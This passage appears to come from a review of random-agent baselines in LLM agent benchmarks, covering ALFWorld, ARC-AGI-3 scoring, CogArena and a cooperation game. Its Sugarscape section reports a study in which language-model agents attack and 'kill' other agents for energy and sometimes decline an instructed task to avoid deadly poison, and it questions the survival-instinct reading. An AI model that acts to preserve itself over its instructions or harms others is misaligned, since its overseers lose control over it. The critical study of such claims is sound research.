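| Descriptions emptied | 74.6% |
| Decoys in the action list | 83.6% |
| Descriptions emptied and decoys added | 23.9% |
| 30% of manipulations fail silently | 87.3% |
| Prompt names the right place | 99.3% |
| Prompt names a wrong place | 64.9% |

The agent solved 123 games normally and 100 with every description emptied, so most of its success did not depend on the descriptions. When the descriptions were emptied and decoys were added to the list, the agent had about the same information as the list-reading version of the Patrol script had with decoys. The agent solved 32 games and the script solved 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

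The agent does use the descriptions when it has them. Chen and Chen took fixed moments from the games, edited either the description or the list so that the correct next action changed, and measured how far the agent's choice moved with the edit. On a scale from 0 (ignored the edit) to 1 (followed it completely), the 7B agent scored 0.50 for descriptions and 0.25 for lists. A smaller model trained by the same method scored 0.24 and 0.44, so it relied more on the list, a difference that success rates alone wouldn't show.

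When an action failed silently, the agent repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually carried on and discovered the problem when a later action wasn't available, so it still solved 87.3% of games but took 7.4 more steps per game. The description-reading version of Patrol, which never checked its results, fell to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens" brought it back to 100%.

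A random agent could not have revealed any of this. Chen and Chen don't report one, but it would have to find the object, take it, clean or heat it and put it in the right place within 50 steps, all by chance. An untrained 1.5B model, which has some knowledge of household objects, solved only 3.0%. Random choice would probably do no better, and compared with that, the trained agent's 91.8% would have looked like overwhelming evidence that it perceives its surroundings. The script shows that a search order and one fact per stop are enough, and that the fact can come from the list.

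A random agent would still be useful in the hardest condition, which combines empty descriptions with decoys. The untrained 7B model solved 8.2% of games in this condition and the trained agent solved 23.9%, but these scores don't show how much of the trained agent's success came from luck rather than a learned search order. The random agent should draw from the same list as the trained agent, including the decoys.

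The agents' training included no decoys or silent failures, so the drops in the table may reflect unfamiliarity. Chen and Chen propose testing this by training a control agent on the altered games. Unfamiliarity can't explain why an agent keeps succeeding without descriptions, so this objection doesn't apply to the 74.6%. Another limitation is that ALFWorld's rooms are very regular. A search order learned from old games would be a much weaker baseline if objects could be anywhere.

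### Random play in game benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small visual games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) ran a random agent on the six games of an early preview, with at most 4,000 actions per game. The random agent completed a median of 6 levels of the private games over five runs. A baseline built on a language model completed 5 in its only run. One run is too few to show that the language model was worse than random, but the result is no evidence that it was better.

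The full benchmark's scoring gives such successes almost no credit. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents the benchmark, the score for a completed level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent used, then squaring the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. According to *Schema* (2026), level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and using fewer actions than the human earns at most a small bonus. Suppose a random agent completes only the first of seven levels, using 1,000 actions where the human used 20. It gets 0.04% for that level, which has a weight of 1 out of 28, so its score for the game is about 0.001%.

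An agent can restart a level at any time, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that each restart counts as an action.

This scoring also hides why an agent is slow. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human keeps 25% of the credit. An agent that completed every level with ten times as many actions as the human would score 1%, although random play would hardly ever complete a whole game. Reporting both the score and the number of completed levels, for the tested agent and for a random agent, would separate slow progress from luck.

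*CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on interactive psychology experiments, measures the chance level directly by running an agent that presses a random valid key on every trial. It ran this random agent ten times on each of ten tasks and scored it with the same code it used for the tested agents. The random agent's average composite score was 31.31, partly because it always got full marks for reaching the end of the experiment. A tested agent that scored 31 would therefore have shown only that it could finish the experiment.

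The random runs also improved the test. *CogArena* looks for patterns in an agent's behaviour, and random responding produced some of them too easily. *CogArena* therefore tightened the criteria for two of these patterns, dropped one and replaced another. In the new runs, each remaining pattern appeared in fewer than half of the random agent's sessions.

A random opponent can also be too weak to be informative. In *RuleSmith*, two versions of a language model, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, played a small strategy game against an agent that chose uniformly among legal actions. Both won every game, so the results couldn't show which was stronger. Against a script with a few greedy rules, such as attacking the nearest enemy, the smaller model won between 54% and 69% of games and the larger one between 62% and 78%. The prompts included strategy advice that depended on the state of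 the game, so these wins partly reflect the advice. Three of the study's authors played against the larger model and won 48 of 60 games.

### Movement and a "survival instinct"

Researchers also use random agents to support claims about what language models tend to do. These claims have no pass mark, so the choice of comparison matters even more.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents collect food on a grid. The grid measured 30 by 30 cells, and each agent received a text list of nearby objects. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The models travelled long distances more often than a random walk would, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as goal-directed exploration.

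The comparison rules out movement in which every step is independent of the last. It leaves open whether the models were exploring with a goal, because a habit of continuing in the same direction has the same effect. A walker that repeats its last direction 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, gets about 2.5 times as far over a long run as one that picks among all four with equal probability. The models' prompts included notes from their last three steps, which could easily encourage such a habit. A persistent walker and a heuristic agent that walks to the nearest visible food would be fairer baselines.

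The paper's main evidence for a survival instinct comes from other experiments, which had no random agent. In one, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini models in 50%, and the other five models never did. The published averages are consistent with six trials per model, which would make 83.3% five trials out of six.

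Agents could attack at every step, and an agent with 20 units can stay put for about 20 steps. A random agent that attacked at 10% of steps would attack at least once in 88% of 20-step trials, so the rate per trial can be high even when the rate per step is low. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o acted randomly, and the models that never attacked clearly didn't fill in the attack field at random. The test also has no natural chance level, because the designer of a random agent has to decide how often it attacks. Attack rates under the same prompt with plenty of food would be a better reference.

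The prompt matters too. It told the models that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it. Adding a sentence saying that the model was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five trials in six to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks may reflect a genuine instinct. It could equally mean that the model was responding to the kind of story the prompt suggested. With so few trials, the difference has a two-sided p-value of 0.08 in an exact test.

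In another experiment, the models had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, most models always complied, moving 14 cells north in nearly every case. A random walker would get that far in fewer than one run in 100,000, so luck can't explain it. When the route led through poison that the prompt called deadly, four of the eight models complied only a third of the time, while three always did. As a control, the safe version shows that most of the models could follow the instruction, but not why some stopped at the poison. They may have avoided death for its own sake, or concluded that a dead agent can't collect treasure.

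### Human-likeness and constant answers

To measure how human a language model's choices are, Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network for each of 25 psychological tasks. Each network learned from human participants' choices to predict what a person would do next. They then had language models play the tasks and recorded the probability the network assigned to each choice. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, and a score closer to zero means the choices were closer to what the network predicts a person would do.

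They compared the models with two simple policies on 20 of the tasks. One chose at random, and the other always gave the single answer that scored best on that task. The random policy scored −1.15, real people −0.44 and the constant policy −0.30. The constant policy did at least as well as people on 17 of the 20 tasks.

Suppose, for example, that people answer "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time, regardless of what came before. The table also includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from people's and is zero when they match.

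| Policy | Average log probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers like people, 80% "no" | −0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers "no" | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Answers at random | −0.92 | 0.22 |

A policy that always says "no" gets the best score because it is never penalised for giving a rarer answer, although nobody behaves that way. The KL divergence doesn't have this flaw. In the study, it was about 0.30 for both the constant and the random policy and close to zero for people. It was between 0.14 and 0.24 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, the two language models for which the team could calculate it.

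Comparison with the random policy therefore shows that the models don't choose evenly among the options. It can't show that they choose like people, because an agent can move away from random by becoming either more human or more repetitive. Comparison with the constant policy revealed the repetition. When the models could see their earlier choices, their scores rose, but for three of the four kinds of memory, 76% to 95% of the rise came from more predictable choices.

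The same problem appears in whole sequences of choices. In a task with two rounds of doors, GPT-5.6 Luna, given its full history, scored above the human level, yet it repeated its first choice of door 95.8% of the time, compared with about half the time for the network trained on human data. In a task where each pump of a balloon earns points but may burst it, people tried to pump about 37 times per balloon, while the language models averaged between 1.5 and 5.3.

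### Random agents in a cooperation game

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used random behaviour both as a baseline and as part of the experiment. They repeated a large human experiment in which players in a network choose, each round, whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 points and the cooperator earns nothing. The team tried nine open models and continued with Llama 4, whose overall rate of cooperation was closest to people's.

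On a regular network of 625 players, cooperation among language-model agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the agents differed much less from one another than people did. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players, while the agents averaged 29.1% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

Some of the human participants may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with ones that cooperated or defected with equal probability. This made fluctuations in cooperation on the regular network more like those in the human data. However, they chose 20% after trying several shares against the same data, so tuning may explain part of the improvement. They call the change an illustration rather than a correction.

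Adding random agents also makes players more varied, even if the language-model agents don't change. If 80% of the population are language-model agents that cooperate about 29% of the time and the rest are random agents that cooperate 50% of the time, the standard deviation rises from 7 percentage points to at least 10. The wider spread is therefore no evidence that the language model represents human differences better.

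The team's reference model is more informative. In it, every player cooperates independently with the same probability, equal to the human average. The team measured how far individual cooperation rates in each simulated population were from those of people, with zero meaning a perfect match. On the regular network, the distance was 0.081 for the mixed population of language models and random agents and 0.085 for the reference model, so the mixture was hardly better. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the reference model was closer to people (0.074) than the language models were, with or without random agents (0.095 and 0.091). When the connections changed every round, the mixed populations were closer to people than the reference model was.

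A simulated population that beats the coin-flip baseline matches people in more than its average, but its agents may still not react to their neighbours as people do. The team tested this separately by plotting how the rate of cooperation changed with the number of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. For players who had themselves just cooperated, the typical gap between the simulated and human curves on the regular network was 40 percentage points. Adding random agents reduced it to 26, probably in part because random agents ignore their neighbours and so pull the average curve towards a flat 50%, whatever the other agents do. Plotting the curve for the language-model agents alone would show whether their responses had become more like people's.
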